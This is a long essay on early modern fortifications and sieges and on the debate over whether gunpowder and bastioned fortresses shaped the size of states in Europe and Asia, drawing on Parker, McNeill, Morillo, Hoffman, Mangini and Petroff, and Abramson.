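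A simple bastioned fortress has a square plan. Its sides are the main walls, or curtains, and at each corner an arrowhead-shaped bastion points away from the center. The two long edges that meet at the bastion's tip are its faces. Two short edges, the flanks, connect the faces to the curtains, which they meet at about a right angle. Guns on a flank can fire straight along the curtain and along the nearer face of the next bastion, because the engineer drew that face on a line that runs back to the flank. A town needed more than four bastions, usually 200 to 300 meters apart, so that muskets could cover the gaps.

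The bastion's pointed shape removed a blind spot. A round tower always blocks the guns on neighboring towers from hitting a patch of ground in front of it. The patch is roughly triangular, and the tip of the bastion fills it.

An attacker approaching the fortress first met the glacis, a long, bare slope that rose gently toward the town. A wide ditch lay behind its crest, and the main wall stood on the far side. Most of the wall was lower than the crest, so a gunner in the fields saw little more than grass and the top of a bank. Engineers often added a ravelin, a triangular outwork that stood in the ditch and hid the wall between two bastions from enemy guns. It was open at the back, so attackers who captured it had no cover from the defenders on the main wall.

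Italians used some of these ideas before they had the complete design. In 1500 French and Florentine guns broke the medieval wall of Pisa, but the Pisans had piled up a bank of earth behind it and held the town. Before the siege of Padua in 1509, the Venetians lowered the old wall, dug a broad ditch and placed guns low to sweep the ditch. The besiegers made several bloody assaults and then withdrew.

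### How sieges proceeded

Cannon could still open a breach, but only from close range, and getting that close took a lot of digging. Besiegers camped beyond cannon range and built two lines of earthworks around the town, one facing inward to contain the garrison and the other facing outward against any relief army. They then dug trenches toward the walls, mostly at night. By the late seventeenth century, besiegers usually dug three long trenches parallel to the walls, each closer than the last. From the third, on the glacis, heavy guns could hit the main wall.

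The besieger offered terms several times during a siege. A garrison that accepted could usually march out with its flags, while a town that fought until the final assault could expect looting and massacre. Both sides could estimate how long the digging would take and the food would last, so many towns surrendered before an assault. In other cases the besieger waited for hunger to force a surrender.

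In 1449, French guns took Harfleur, which had medieval walls, in 17 days. Spain's siege of Ostend, a port in Flanders, by contrast, lasted from 1601 to 1604 because ships kept supplying the garrison. Breda, an inland town, surrendered to Spain in 1625 after nine months, and the Dutch recaptured it twelve years later. In 1629 the Dutch besieged 's-Hertogenbosch, which had a Spanish garrison, for four and a half months. Their army numbered 25,000 and their siege works were 40 kilometers long, according to *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century…*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes.

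Attackers later regained some of the advantage. The French engineer Vauban, who developed the method of three parallel trenches, took Maastricht in 1673 about two weeks after his men began digging. A single fortress might then delay an army for weeks instead of years, but an invader facing dozens of them still needed several summers to get through.

### Roberts and Parker on the military revolution

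The fortress is central to a long debate about why European armies and governments grew. Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, started the debate with a lecture in Belfast in 1955. He argued that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660, when Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced large squares of pikemen with thin lines of musketeers who fired in volleys. These tactics required long training, and trained men were too valuable to dismiss after each campaign, so rulers kept standing armies. With better troops, generals could attempt more ambitious strategies, which needed larger armies, and these required more taxes and officials. Rogers notes that historians accepted the idea almost without challenge for two decades.

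In *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, Parker (1976) agreed that armies had grown, about tenfold between 1530 and 1710, but he thought the growth began too early for Roberts's explanation. The Habsburg emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before the birth of Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander whom Roberts credited with the new tactics. Parker attributed the first large increase, in the 1530s, to the number of men needed to surround a bastioned town and starve it out.

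Fortresses also needed garrisons. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden was Roberts's main example of a general who sought decisive battles, but most of his soldiers were in garrisons or conducting sieges. According to the University of Oregon notes, he had about 183,000 men in the early 1630s. Of these, 62,000 were in 98 German garrisons, 66,000 were conducting sieges and 34,000 were guarding Sweden and Finland, which left about 20,000 for his main army.

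Parker also compared regions. In Hungary, the Low Countries and, after 1529, northern Italy, where the new fortresses were common, wars consisted mainly of sieges, and even a complete victory in the field did not make well-defended towns surrender. In central France, the British Isles and Germany, which had few of these fortresses, battles were more frequent and mattered more. This supports his case, but rulers built fortresses where they expected the most fighting, on plains with many rich towns, where sieges would have been important anyway. Even in the regions with few fortresses, battles were rarely decisive. Sweden won four major battles in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) without ending it.

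Parker argued in *The Military Revolution* (1988) that the fortress helped stop the Habsburgs from dominating Europe. Charles V ruled Spain, its American colonies, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy. His successors in Spain spent eighty years (1568–1648) trying to put down the Dutch revolt. The Spanish army in the Low Countries was arguably the best in Europe and had 86,000 men by 1574, but it had to take the rebel towns one by one. Devereaux lists eight bankruptcies of the Spanish crown between 1557 and 1653, caused mainly by military spending. Unpaid Spanish troops mutinied repeatedly. By Fearon's test, such a long and indecisive war means defense was very strong in the Low Countries.

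The Habsburgs also faced obstacles other than fortresses. In 1547 Charles defeated the Protestant princes of Germany at Mühlberg, in a region with few bastions. Five years later several princes allied with France and forced him to flee across the Alps, so an opposing alliance was enough to undo that victory. The Dutch had a strong navy and could flood their land, and Spain was often at war with France or the Ottomans at the same time. Fortresses probably gave these other obstacles more time to take effect.

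### Lynn and Black

Parker's figures for the size of armies show how uneven the growth was.

| Decade | Spain | France | Dutch Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | 20,000 | 40,000 | did not exist |
| 1550s | 150,000 | 50,000 | did not exist |
| 1590s | 200,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1630s | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 1670s | 70,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| 1700s | 50,000 (Spain itself only) | 400,000 | 100,000 |

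The American historian John Lynn tested Parker's explanation on French sieges in a 1991 article. If bastioned fortresses required larger besieging armies, French siege armies should have grown as the design spread. Lynn did not find this pattern, and he thought Europe's growing population and wealth better explained larger armies. The table offers some support for his view, since France's army grew by only a quarter between the 1470s and the 1550s, when the new fortresses were spreading, and its largest increase came after the 1670s. Garrisons may have added more to army size than sieges did, because every new fortress needed permanent troops.

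The British historian Jeremy Black disputed both the dates and the direction of cause. In a passage that Parker quotes, he placed the major changes in the Middle Ages or after 1660 and called the century between 1560 and 1660 one of "limited change". He also argued that governments grew stronger first and could then support larger armies. In *The Military Revolution in Early Europe*, Parrott asks whether war changed European states between 1500 and 1750 or the states changed war.

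Some of Parker's evidence supports Black. Armies stopped growing for four decades after the 1530s, although fortresses continued to spread, because no government had the organization to mobilize, pay and supply more men. Spain could borrow against up to ten years of future revenue but still left its soldiers unpaid. The Dutch, who repaid their loans on time, could raise a million florins in two days at 3% interest, and they fought Spain from 1621 to 1648 without a single mutiny. Fortresses increased the demand for soldiers, but a state's finances determined how many it could keep. Gennaioli and Voth's finding that richer states won more battles only after 1650 also fits Black's dates better than Roberts's.

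### Siena and Antwerp

The new fortress did not always protect small polities, even among the Italian city-states, which had it first. In 1553 the republic of Siena began to build modern fortifications against an expected attack from Florence. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) reports that Siena spent so much on them that it could not pay enough mercenaries to defend them. The paper also says the city then surrendered quickly, but the siege lasted from January 1554 to April 1555. Florentine and imperial troops defeated the army that was supporting Siena and, unable to storm the city, waited until it ran out of food. Siena lost its independence because it could not afford both strong defenses and a sufficient army, and in 1557 it passed to the duke of Florence.

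Antwerp was much richer, and its new walls, begun in 1542, were a success. But Mangini and Petroff note that the walls put a lasting strain on the city's finances and left it less able to defend itself in the religious conflicts of the 1560s. In 1585 it surrendered to a Spanish army after a siege of more than a year. Antwerp was a self-governing city within the Habsburg Low Countries, so it illustrates the heavy cost of fortification but is not an example of an independent state disappearing.

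Even the richest cities found the new defenses expensive. Amsterdam's 22 bastions cost 11 million florins, while the whole Dutch Republic spent an average of 13 million a year on its war with Spain in the 1620s. Spending also continued after construction. The Spanish improved the fortifications of Gravelines, a town on the border with France, from 1528 to 1536, and began further work in 1556 and 1640. The French captured the town in the 1650s and rebuilt its fortifications once more.

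### Why fortify only the border

Bean's fixed-cost argument explains part of Siena's problem, and Mangini and Petroff add a geographic explanation. Fortified towns along a state's border also protect the towns behind them, which don't need expensive walls of their own. Invaders could not easily go around the border towns, because they wanted to tax or loot them and because the garrisons could attack from behind. A larger territory has more interior for each kilometer of border, so its defense costs less per town.

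A square grid of cities illustrates this. In a block of 3 by 3, only the middle city has neighbors on all sides, so the block must wall 8 of its 9 cities. A block of 10 by 10 must wall 36 of 100. For a block with *n* cities on each side, where *n* is at least 2:

share of cities that need walls = 4 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

Suppose that one set of walls costs 100 and that all the cities in a block share the bill equally.

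| Block | Cities | Cities that need walls | Cost per city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 8 | 89 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 24 | 49 |
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| 30 by 30 | 900 | 116 | 13 |

If each city can afford at most 50, the smallest block of cities that can defend itself is 7 by 7. With the old walls, which cost perhaps 20, every city could have defended itself alone.

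A hundred independent cities could in theory form a league and share the cost in the same way. The difficulty is free riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. In the 10 by 10 block, each of the 64 interior cities owes 36 for walls elsewhere. If one refuses, it saves 36, and each of the other 99 pays only about 0.36 more. But if all 64 refuse, the 36 border cities must pay 100 each, twice what they can afford.

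Mangini and Petroff describe two further problems. A border city has little reason to build stronger walls than it needs for its own safety, even if the interior depends on them. And a rich interior city may spend its money on its own walls, which are less useful to the others. Members of a league who expect to deal with each other for a long time may cooperate anyway, but this works less well if an enemy might conquer some of them before they can help in return. A state can tax all its cities and decide where to build. The theory does not cover whether cities would join such a state willingly or by force.

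The paper gives three examples of leagues in trouble. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading cities, won territory from Denmark in the fourteenth century but gave it up because no member wanted to pay to hold it. In the Dutch Republic, the city of Delft prevented The Hague from building walls and then, when the Spanish approached, suggested burning The Hague down. In Switzerland, Protestant and Catholic members of the confederacy went to war with each other in 1529 and 1531.

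The Dutch and Swiss alliances are weak support for the theory, because both did well. The Dutch won their independence from the strongest monarchy in Europe, and the Swiss kept theirs until 1798. The Dutch limited free riding by assigning each province a fixed share of the war budget, and Holland paid more than half. Mangini and Petroff reasonably call the Dutch republic a hybrid of a centralized state and independent cities, but that means cities could share the cost of defense while keeping most of their self-government.

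### The evidence from 6,378 towns

To test the theory, Mangini and Petroff digitized a 1988 map by the German historian Heinz Stoob, which shows 6,378 fortified towns between central France and the Polish-Russian border. The map records the type of each town's walls and the period when they were built. Only bastions and bulwarks (earth-reinforced walls of a simpler shape) could withstand cannon. Mangini and Petroff combined these data with maps of Europe's political borders at five-year intervals.

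They first test whether new walls moved toward borders. For each town, they divided its distance to the nearest border by its distance to the center of the state. This ratio was about 65% lower for walls built after 1450 than for earlier ones. Among the later walls, it was about a third lower for bastions than for bulwarks, so the most expensive defenses were closest to the border. On a map of eastern France, new fortifications follow the advancing frontier.

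The measure uses each town's lowest ratio during a period. Borders moved more after 1450, so more towns would have been near a border at some point, which could account for part of the drop. Comparing bastions with bulwarks avoids this problem because both date from the same period, but the comparison covers only 483 walls and has weaker statistical support.

The second test divides the map into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometers from north to south, and measures the length of border that disappeared in each. Before 1600, squares that eventually received a bastion or bulwark lost about as much border as the others. After 1600 they lost considerably more, especially during the Thirty Years' War. The delay is awkward for the theory, since the fortress design was mature by about 1525. Mangini and Petroff reply that cities would give up their independence only under a serious threat,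 and that the Thirty Years' War was the first to threaten nearly all the towns in their data.

This is the most important test for the size of polities, but it has two serious weaknesses. Stoob's map dates the later walls only to some time between 1450 and 1800, so the test can't establish whether a town fortified before or after the border near it disappeared. France often fortified towns after capturing them, which suggests that expansion sometimes caused the walls. The test also counts borders that disappeared but doesn't subtract new ones. If France and Spain take a district from each other several times, the test counts each capture as consolidation, although both states still exist.

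The third test uses limestone, a common material for walls and mortar. If cities paid for their own walls, those close to limestone should have built more of them, and the link should have weakened once states paid. Before 1450, doubling the distance to limestone lowered a town's chance of having a mortared wall by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. After 1450 the link disappeared. The paper's text wrongly describes the change in the link as negative, but its table shows a positive number, as the theory requires. The effect is tiny, however, and far fewer towns built walls of any kind after 1450, so the measured link would have shrunk even if the cost of stone had mattered as much as before.

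In a related analysis, towns that had no stone wall before 1450 but later received bastions or bulwarks were about 22% closer to a vanished border than towns that never had more than earth or wood defenses. This fits the idea that states paid for fortifications where they needed them, but the difference is not statistically significant in one of the three versions of the analysis.

The data leave out Britain, western France and nearly all of Italy, including Siena. The historical borders are also open to dispute. In another draft, listed on the research website *Historical Political Economy*, Petroff and Anna Grzymala-Busse find that different definitions of a state lead to very different conclusions about how European states developed. The fortification paper was still a draft in 2026. It has fairly good evidence that states concentrated expensive defenses near their borders, but much less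 evidence that the price of those defenses caused cities to merge into states.

### Strong defense and cheap defense

The bastioned fortress strengthened defense, which helped small polities, but it also made defense more expensive, which hurt them. Suppose that an old wall with its garrison costs 20 and that an attacker without cannon must spend 60 to take it, a ratio of three to one. A bastioned fortress costs 200 and an attacker must spend 1,000 to take it, so by this measure defense has improved to five to one. But a town that can spend only 50 cannot buy the new fortress, and a neighbor with siege guns can now break its old wall for 30. A kingdom with 2,000 to spend can fortify several towns on its border and also attack the small town.

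A small polity that could pay for these defenses was much safer than before, because few enemies could afford to besiege it. The clearest example is the Dutch Republic, which broke away from a much larger empire. Another is Malta, which belonged to the Knights of Saint John, a Catholic military order. In 1565 its forts held out against a large Ottoman army for almost four months, until help arrived from Spanish-ruled Sicily. The knights governed a small island, but they had income from estates across Catholic Europe. Mangini and Petroff use the same reasoning to explain why many small states survived for so long in Abramson's data on European borders.

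Within kingdoms, the high price of bastioned fortresses mostly helped the crown. Devereaux points out that the return of strong defenses did not break up kingdoms as castles once had, because hardly any noble could afford such a fortress and the large garrison it needed. Rich towns could sometimes afford both. La Rochelle, a Protestant port on the Atlantic coast of France, held out against Louis XIII for fourteen months in 1627 and 1628, until most of its people had starved. The king then had its walls torn down.

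## Gunpowder outside western Europe

In western Europe, siege guns had a clear advantage over walls for less than a century before engineers developed the bastioned fortress. Few rulers in Asia built such fortresses, so heavy guns might have favored large polities there for much longer. By 1600 three Muslim dynasties ruled most of the land between Hungary and Bengal: the Ottomans from Constantinople, the Safavids in Iran and the Mughals in northern India. Marshall Hodgson, an American historian of Islam, called them "gunpowder empires" in *The Venture of Islam* (1974). His colleague William McNeill, in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800*, extended the idea to Russia and, with reservations, to China and Japan.

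McNeill argues that a rebel or weaker neighbor who lost a battle in the open could no longer save himself by retreating to a fortress, because heavy guns could quickly break its walls. This favored a central ruler only if nobody else had such guns. In McNeill's account, central authorities united large territories wherever they managed to monopolize the new artillery.

McNeill uses western Europe as the contrast. The best gunmakers of the 1470s worked in the Low Countries for the duke of Burgundy. After the duke's death in 1477, France and the Habsburgs divided his lands, and the gunmakers with them. McNeill speculates that a ruler who held the whole region for a generation might have dominated western Europe. By the 1520s it was too late, because although Charles V could drive French armies out of Italy, he could not expect fortresses in France to fall as soon as he attacked them.

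McNeill's thesis is narrower than the general rule that easy attack makes polities larger, because a monopoly is a lead in weapons rather than a shift in the offense-defense balance. The thesis also depends on sieges having decided the conquests, and the extent to which they did varied a good deal from one empire to another.

### Ottomans and Safavids

The Ottomans adopted guns early and used them well. Their cannon broke the walls of Constantinople in 1453. The Janissaries were an Ottoman infantry corps of slave soldiers recruited mainly from Christian villages, and McNeill thinks that in the sixteenth century they may have had more handguns than any other force in the world. But the dynasty ruled much of the Balkans and western Anatolia by 1400, decades before cannon could break a strong wall.

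Two battles in the open decided the Ottoman Empire's largest single conquest, that of Syria and Egypt in 1516 and 1517. In both, field guns and handguns helped to defeat the cavalry of the Mamluk sultans. The Mamluk governor of Aleppo deserted during the first battle, and the Ottomans later made him governor of Egypt. Siege guns contributed more at Belgrade in 1521 and Rhodes in 1522, although Rhodes held out for nearly six months.

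Most Ottoman soldiers were cavalrymen who lived on the revenue of land the sultan had assigned them. They assembled in spring and went home in the fall, which limited how far from home they could fight. At Chaldiran in 1514, Ottoman gunners behind a line of wagons broke a charge by the Safavid shah, Ismail. The Ottomans occupied his capital, Tabriz, but could not stay. In 1529 they reached Vienna late in the season without their heavy siege guns and left within weeks. Boulding's gradient explains the empire's limits better than artillery explains its growth, and McNeill himself attributes the survival of the Safavids and Habsburg Austria to their distance from Constantinople.

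The Safavid case is weaker still. Ismail had conquered most of Iran by 1510 with tribal horsemen who revered him as a holy figure, and he acquired large numbers of guns only after Chaldiran. The historian Michael Axworthy argues that the Safavids added firearms to an older style of fighting with lance and bow and never took to heavy cannon (excerpted on the blog Far Outliers as *Safavid Persia as "Gunpowder Empire"*, 2018). McNeill doubts that the Safavid state should count as a gunpowder empire.

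Guns did strengthen the shah inside Iran for a time. Around 1600, Abbas I had about 12,000 musketeers and a reported 500 cannon under his own command, which he could use against the tribal chiefs whose horsemen had put his dynasty on the throne. To pay for the new army, he took provinces from the chiefs and collected the revenue himself. His successors let the army decline. When Afghan rebels besieged the capital, Isfahan, in 1722, they had almost no heavy artillery and starved the city into surrender.

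### Mughal India and Muscovy

Babur, a prince from central Asia, founded the Mughal empire in 1526 by defeating the sultan of Delhi in a field battle at Panipat. He placed light guns and men with matchlocks (guns fired with a slow-burning cord) behind a line of carts, and sent mounted archers around the flanks of the sultan's larger army. The victory did not secure the empire. An Afghan rival had driven out Babur's son Humayun by 1540, and Humayun returned fifteen years later with new followers. McNeill gives as much weight to horses as to guns. Horses bred poorly in the Indian climate, so whoever controlled the supply from the north had an advantage.

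The reign of Humayun's son Akbar (1556 to 1605) fits McNeill's argument better. Many of his opponents were Rajputs, Hindu warrior lords with forts on steep hills. His army took four months to capture Chittor in 1567 and 1568, and it relied on mines and covered trenches as well as guns. At Ranthambor in 1569 his men dragged heavy guns up a neighboring hill, and the fort soon surrendered. Its lord then entered Akbar's service.

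Akbar made similar bargains with other Rajput rulers, who kept their ancestral lands, led cavalry for him and in several cases married their daughters into his family. Regular taxes paid for the cavalry. Siege guns made refusing such a bargain more dangerous, but they could not replace bargaining, and even a century later they often failed. Golconda, a rich fortress in southern India, held out against Mughal guns and mines for eight months in 1687, until an officer inside opened a gate.

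McNeill credits cannon with helping Ivan III, who ruled Muscovy from 1462 to 1505, conquer nearly all the other Russian principalities. These conquests depended on river transport. Almost every Russian town stood on a river, and crews could move guns by barge in summer and by sleigh in winter, so a single artillery train could threaten them all. Rivers therefore reduced the loss of strength with distance for the weapon that was hardest to move.

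Cannon played a smaller part in the individual conquests. Novgorod, Ivan III's largest rival, lost the decisive battle in 1471 to Muscovite horsemen and submitted after a blockade in 1478. When Ivan marched on Tver in 1485, many of its nobles changed sides. Gunpowder mattered more in 1552, when Ivan IV took the Tatar city of Kazan on the Volga. He brought about 150 guns, but gunpowder charges in tunnels opened the main breaches. His earlier campaigns had failed, and this time his men had first built a supply base nearby from timber floated down the river.

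### Japan after 1543

Guns reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese travelers on a Chinese ship brought matchlocks to an island in the south. The known date makes it easier to establish what they changed. Japan had by then been divided for more than sixty years among warlords called daimyo, each with his own domain, army and laws. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) treats the domains as independent states and compares Japan with the whole of Europe instead of with a single kingdom. He reasons that if guns produced mass infantry and stronger government, both should appear in Japan well after 1543.

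In Japan, stronger domain governments and larger armies appeared before guns became important in battle in the 1560s. By 1491 Hojo Soun, one of the first of the new daimyo, was keeping conquered land under his own administration and using the income to pay his army. Other daimyo issued law codes, surveyed land and paid their followers in rice instead of granting them estates. Villagers who wanted protection from local warriors turned to the daimyo and served him as foot soldiers. Before 1477 a force in the tens of thousands was rare and drew on all of Japan. By the 1540s and 1550s, single domains could raise that many men.

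Cost was one reason for the change. A set of maxims linked to a daimyo who died in 1481 advises against paying 10,000 cash for a famous sword, because the same money buys spears for a hundred men. The spearmen also had to stand firm against cavalry. Morillo argues that infantry can do this only if each man trusts his neighbors not to run, and that strangers learn this trust by training together. Only a government with a steady income can keep them together long enough to learn it. Once a daimyo had such troops, he could add guns by giving them to some of his archers.

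Morillo makes a convincing case that guns did not create Japan's large armies or its stronger governments. His argument is less conclusive about unification, because most of it came after guns were in use. The warlord Oda Nobunaga took Kyoto, the imperial capital, in 1568, and massed gunners helped him win a major battle at Nagashino in 1575. McNeill credits guns with a prominent part in uniting the country.

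However, the number of domains had been falling since 1477, and Nobunaga's rivals also had guns. By the 1570s, according to Morillo, the leading daimyo were so strong that none could hope to eliminate all the others, and unification came as much by federation as by conquest. Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, let many daimyo keep their domains if they submitted. The descendants of Hojo Soun refused to submit, and in 1590 Hideyoshi surrounded their castle at Odawara with a reported 200,000 men. Cannon contributed little to the castle's surrender three months later.

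Tokugawa Ieyasu won the last great war among the daimyo in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military governors, until 1868. McNeill dates the family's effective monopoly of gunmaking to 1625, so in Japan the monopoly followed unification, though it may have helped to preserve it. More than 200 daimyo still kept their own soldiers and governed their own land under the shogun, so by a strict definition Japan still contained many polities.

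### Chinese walls

China had guns long before any of these states and did not need them to become large. *Firearms* (Chase 2003) dates the earliest known formula for gunpowder probably to the ninth century and cites a twelfth-century Chinese sculpture that seems to show a man with a gun. The Ming dynasty, which expelled the Mongols in 1368, used guns on a large scale. Its rules required one soldier in ten to be a gunner by 1380 and one in three by 1466, a share that European armies reached only in the mid-1500s, according to a Bookish.Asia review of Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016).

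Most of these guns were small and meant for use against men. In a post for The Page 99 Test (2016), Andrade, a historian of China, attributes this to Chinese city walls, which were about ten times as thick as medieval European ones and sloped, with a core of packed earth. Even the largest European siege guns would have done little damage to them, so Chinese gunmakers had no reason to build such guns. In Europe, a somewhat larger gun could already damage a thin stone wall, which made a still larger one worth trying.

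McNeill's explanation is that metal was scarce in China and that officials distrusted any weapon that might make generals powerful. Andrade replies that the Chinese had both the metal and the skill. Andrade's account better explains why the Chinese used so many small guns but so few large ones. But it may overstate how safe the walls were, since Chinese armies used Portuguese cannon against fortifications in the mid-sixteenth century.

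If Andrade is right about the walls, China doesn't fit the rule that strong defense keeps polities small. Its cities had something close to the cannon-proof wall many centuries before Italy did, yet one dynasty usually ruled them all. This was because court-appointed officials had governed most walled towns since the Qin unification, while in Europe lords or self-governing cities often controlled the equivalent strongholds. Strong walls protected the Ming from invaders and rebels as long as the officials stayed loyal. In 1644 rebels took Beijing, and a Ming general let the Manchus, a people from the northeast, through the frontier defenses to fight the rebels. The Manchus stayed and ruled China as the Qing dynasty.

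Chase explains the slow development of Chinese guns differently, and he applies his explanation to all of Eurasia. Early guns were of little use against nomads on horseback, who had no towns to bombard and rarely stood still. Western Europe and Japan faced no such enemies, and guns improved fastest there. Russia and the Ottomans faced them on only some of their borders and developed guns more slowly. In China, India and most of the Middle East, nomads were the main concern, and rulers tended to neglect guns. Chase's and Andrade's explanations can both be true, since large guns were of little use against either the thick walls inside China or the nomads outside it.

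### Hoffman's tournament

War was common almost everywhere, as Scheidel (2017) notes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, although historians have often said that Europeans improved guns because they were always at war. Scheidel's essay reviews a 2015 book of the same title by the economic historian Philip Hoffman. Hoffman had set out his answer in a working paper, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, which argues that competition among western European rulers took the form of a winner-take-all tournament.

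In the model, two rulers can fight for a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost, *b*, to set up an army and the means to fund it. He then buys military resources at a cost of *c* per unit, which is low if he can tax and borrow easily. His chance of winning equals his share of all the resources that the two of them buy. If *c*₁ is the stronger ruler's cost and *c*₂ the weaker one's, the weaker ruler will fight only if:

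*P* ≥ *b* × (1 + *c*₂ ÷ *c*₁)²

If both fight, they buy a total of *P* ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂) units. The table uses an invented prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and a cost of 1 per unit for the stronger ruler.

| Weaker ruler's cost per unit | Smallest prize he will fight for | Result | Total resources bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | War | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | War | 33 |
| 3 | 160 | Weaker ruler gives way | Almost none |

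Well-matched rulers thus fight more readily and spend more. Hoffman adds learning by doing, in which each unit of resources spent on war brings a chance of finding a better weapon or method. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, lists Hoffman's conditions for rapid progress with guns: rulers must fight often, spend heavily, use gunpowder in particular, and be able to adopt each other's improvements easily.

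Only western Europe met all these conditions for several centuries. The emperor of China was usually much richer than any neighbor, as in the last row of the table, and his most dangerous enemies were nomads. Japan stopped fighting after the early seventeenth century. Indian rulers fought constantly with guns in the eighteenth century but had trouble raising revenue. The Ottomans spent much of their revenue on cavalry and galleys.

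In Hoffman's model, division among well-matched states produces better guns, not the reverse. He traces Europe's division to its political history after the fall of Rome, including the popes' efforts to stop any ruler from dominating western Christendom. In the model, the division could last through rapid innovation because each ruler copied his rivals' improvements, so none kept a lead long enough to conquer the rest.

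### Sharman on European expansion

Hoffman's book also argues that this technology let private European expeditions conquer much of the world, according to a review in H-France. The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to the publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, he argues instead that Europeans were able to expand because they deferred to strong Asian and African polities, disease greatly aided them in the Americas, and land-based rulers cared little about who controlled the sea.

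The size of the expeditions supports him, since Europe's large drilled armies stayed in Europe. Francisco Pizarro had about 170 men when he attacked the Inca empire. The *New York Journal of Books* review of *Empires of the Weak* attributes the Spanish victories in the Americas to local allies and disease rather than better weapons. In Asia, Europeans held mostly ports and islands, and sometimes lost them. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong took the main Dutch fortress on Taiwan in 1662 after a nine-month siege. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughals in 1686 and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine in 1690. StrategyPage's review of the book points out that the great land empires of the period outside the Americas belonged to Asian dynasties.

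Sharman's argument is less secure at sea and after 1750. Some Asian rulers did contest the Indian Ocean. McNeill describes how Portuguese ships with heavy guns destroyed a much larger Muslim fleet off Diu, in western India, in 1509. The light ships of the Indian Ocean could not withstand the recoil of such guns, so the Portuguese had a technical advantage at sea, though it was of little use inland. The East India Company gained control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before industrial weapons existed. McNeill credits European drill, but most of the drilled soldiers were Indian, and the Company won its key battle at Plassey partly by making a deal with one of the enemy's commanders.

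### Guns without uniform results

Western Europe had the best guns but remained among the most divided parts of Eurasia, which is evidence against the thesis that heavy guns made polities larger. The comparison could hide a real effect of guns on size, however, because nearness to the steppe may have both encouraged large empires and discouraged the development of guns.

Comparing each empire with earlier ones in the same region avoids that problem. The Delhi sultanate ruled most of India around 1335 without cannon, though only briefly. Iran and China had been parts of larger empires under the Mongols, and the Byzantines had once held most of what the Ottomans later ruled around the eastern Mediterranean. Guns were therefore not necessary for empires of this size. Guns may have helped some empires last longer, as McNeill suggests for the Mughals, but the Safavid empire lasted little more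 than two centuries, and the Ottoman empire survived long after its guns had fallen behind.

McNeill's thesis holds up best as an account of internal consolidation. A ruler with most of the heavy guns and the revenue to maintain them had an advantage over lords in old forts, as Akbar and the rulers of Muscovy did. Something similar happened in France in the fifteenth century. Gaining this advantage required a government that could already collect taxes and keep the loyalty of powerful subjects, so Morillo's order of events, in which government came before guns, is a better general guide than Hodgson's label.

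Firearms also helped reduce the number of polities on the steppe, where mounted archers had held an advantage for more than two thousand years. As handguns improved and Russia built lines of forts and palisades, raiding became more dangerous for the Tatars. Russia and the Qing agreed on a border in 1689, and in the 1750s Qing armies destroyed the Zunghars, the last great nomad power. The Zunghars also had guns, but the Qing won partly because they could stock grain depots far out on the steppe. With these supplies, a Qing army could stay long enough to catch the nomads, who had always been able to escape on horseback.

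## Counting Europe's states from 1100 to 1790

Whether Europe's states became larger in the age of gunpowder depends partly on how one measures size. In a hypothetical region of ten states, the largest holds 55% of the land and the other nine hold 5% each. Five of the small states then split in half, perhaps because their rulers divide them between two sons. The region now has fifteen states, and the median state is half as big as before. But most of the land has the same rulers, and the largest state still holds 55%.

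Territorial concentration, the chance that two random points lie in the same state, reflects this better. To calculate it, square each state's share of the land and add up the results:

concentration before the split = 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

concentration after the split = 0.55² + 4 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.025² = 0.319

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the largest of the original ten states conquers four neighbors, and two of the remaining five then split in half.

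| | Number of states | Mean size | Median size | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.325 |
| Five small states split | 15 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 0.319 |
| Largest conquers four, two others split | 8 | 12.5% | 3.75% | 0.573 |

After the conquests there are fewer states, and their mean size is larger but their median size is smaller, so whether the region seems to have consolidated depends on the measure. Something similar happened in Europe, which is one reason two careful studies of the same borders disagree about whether war made states larger.

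### Abramson's count

Bean and Tilly both expected small states to disappear as war became more expensive. The political scientist Scott Abramson tested this in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), using data on all the European states he could identify between 1100 and 1790. Earlier work had concentrated on the great powers, which had survived.

Abramson defines a state as an organization with a near-monopoly of force over a fixed territory. In practice, he counts a territory as a state if no foreign army occupies it, its government can tax, and it has its own executive. Lands that share a ruler count as one state, even if they keep separate parliaments. The German city of Lübeck counts as a state from 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls, and Brittany counts as one until France absorbs it. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German lands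 under an elected emperor, counts as many separate states. The county of Nassau enters the data as one state in 1160. Two brothers divided it in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303, so by then inheritance had produced four states.

Between 1400 and 1790, the mean size of a state rose from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers. A few very large states account for the rise, so it supports Bean and Tilly less strongly than it seems to. For nearly the whole period, at least three-quarters of all states were smaller than the mean. Abramson therefore averaged the logarithms of the sizes, which gives the largest states much less weight. By this measure, the typical state shrank from about 8,400 square kilometers in 1100, roughly the size of Corsica, to about 550 in 1790, roughly the size of the Isle of Man. The median fell even further, from about 15,100 to 290.

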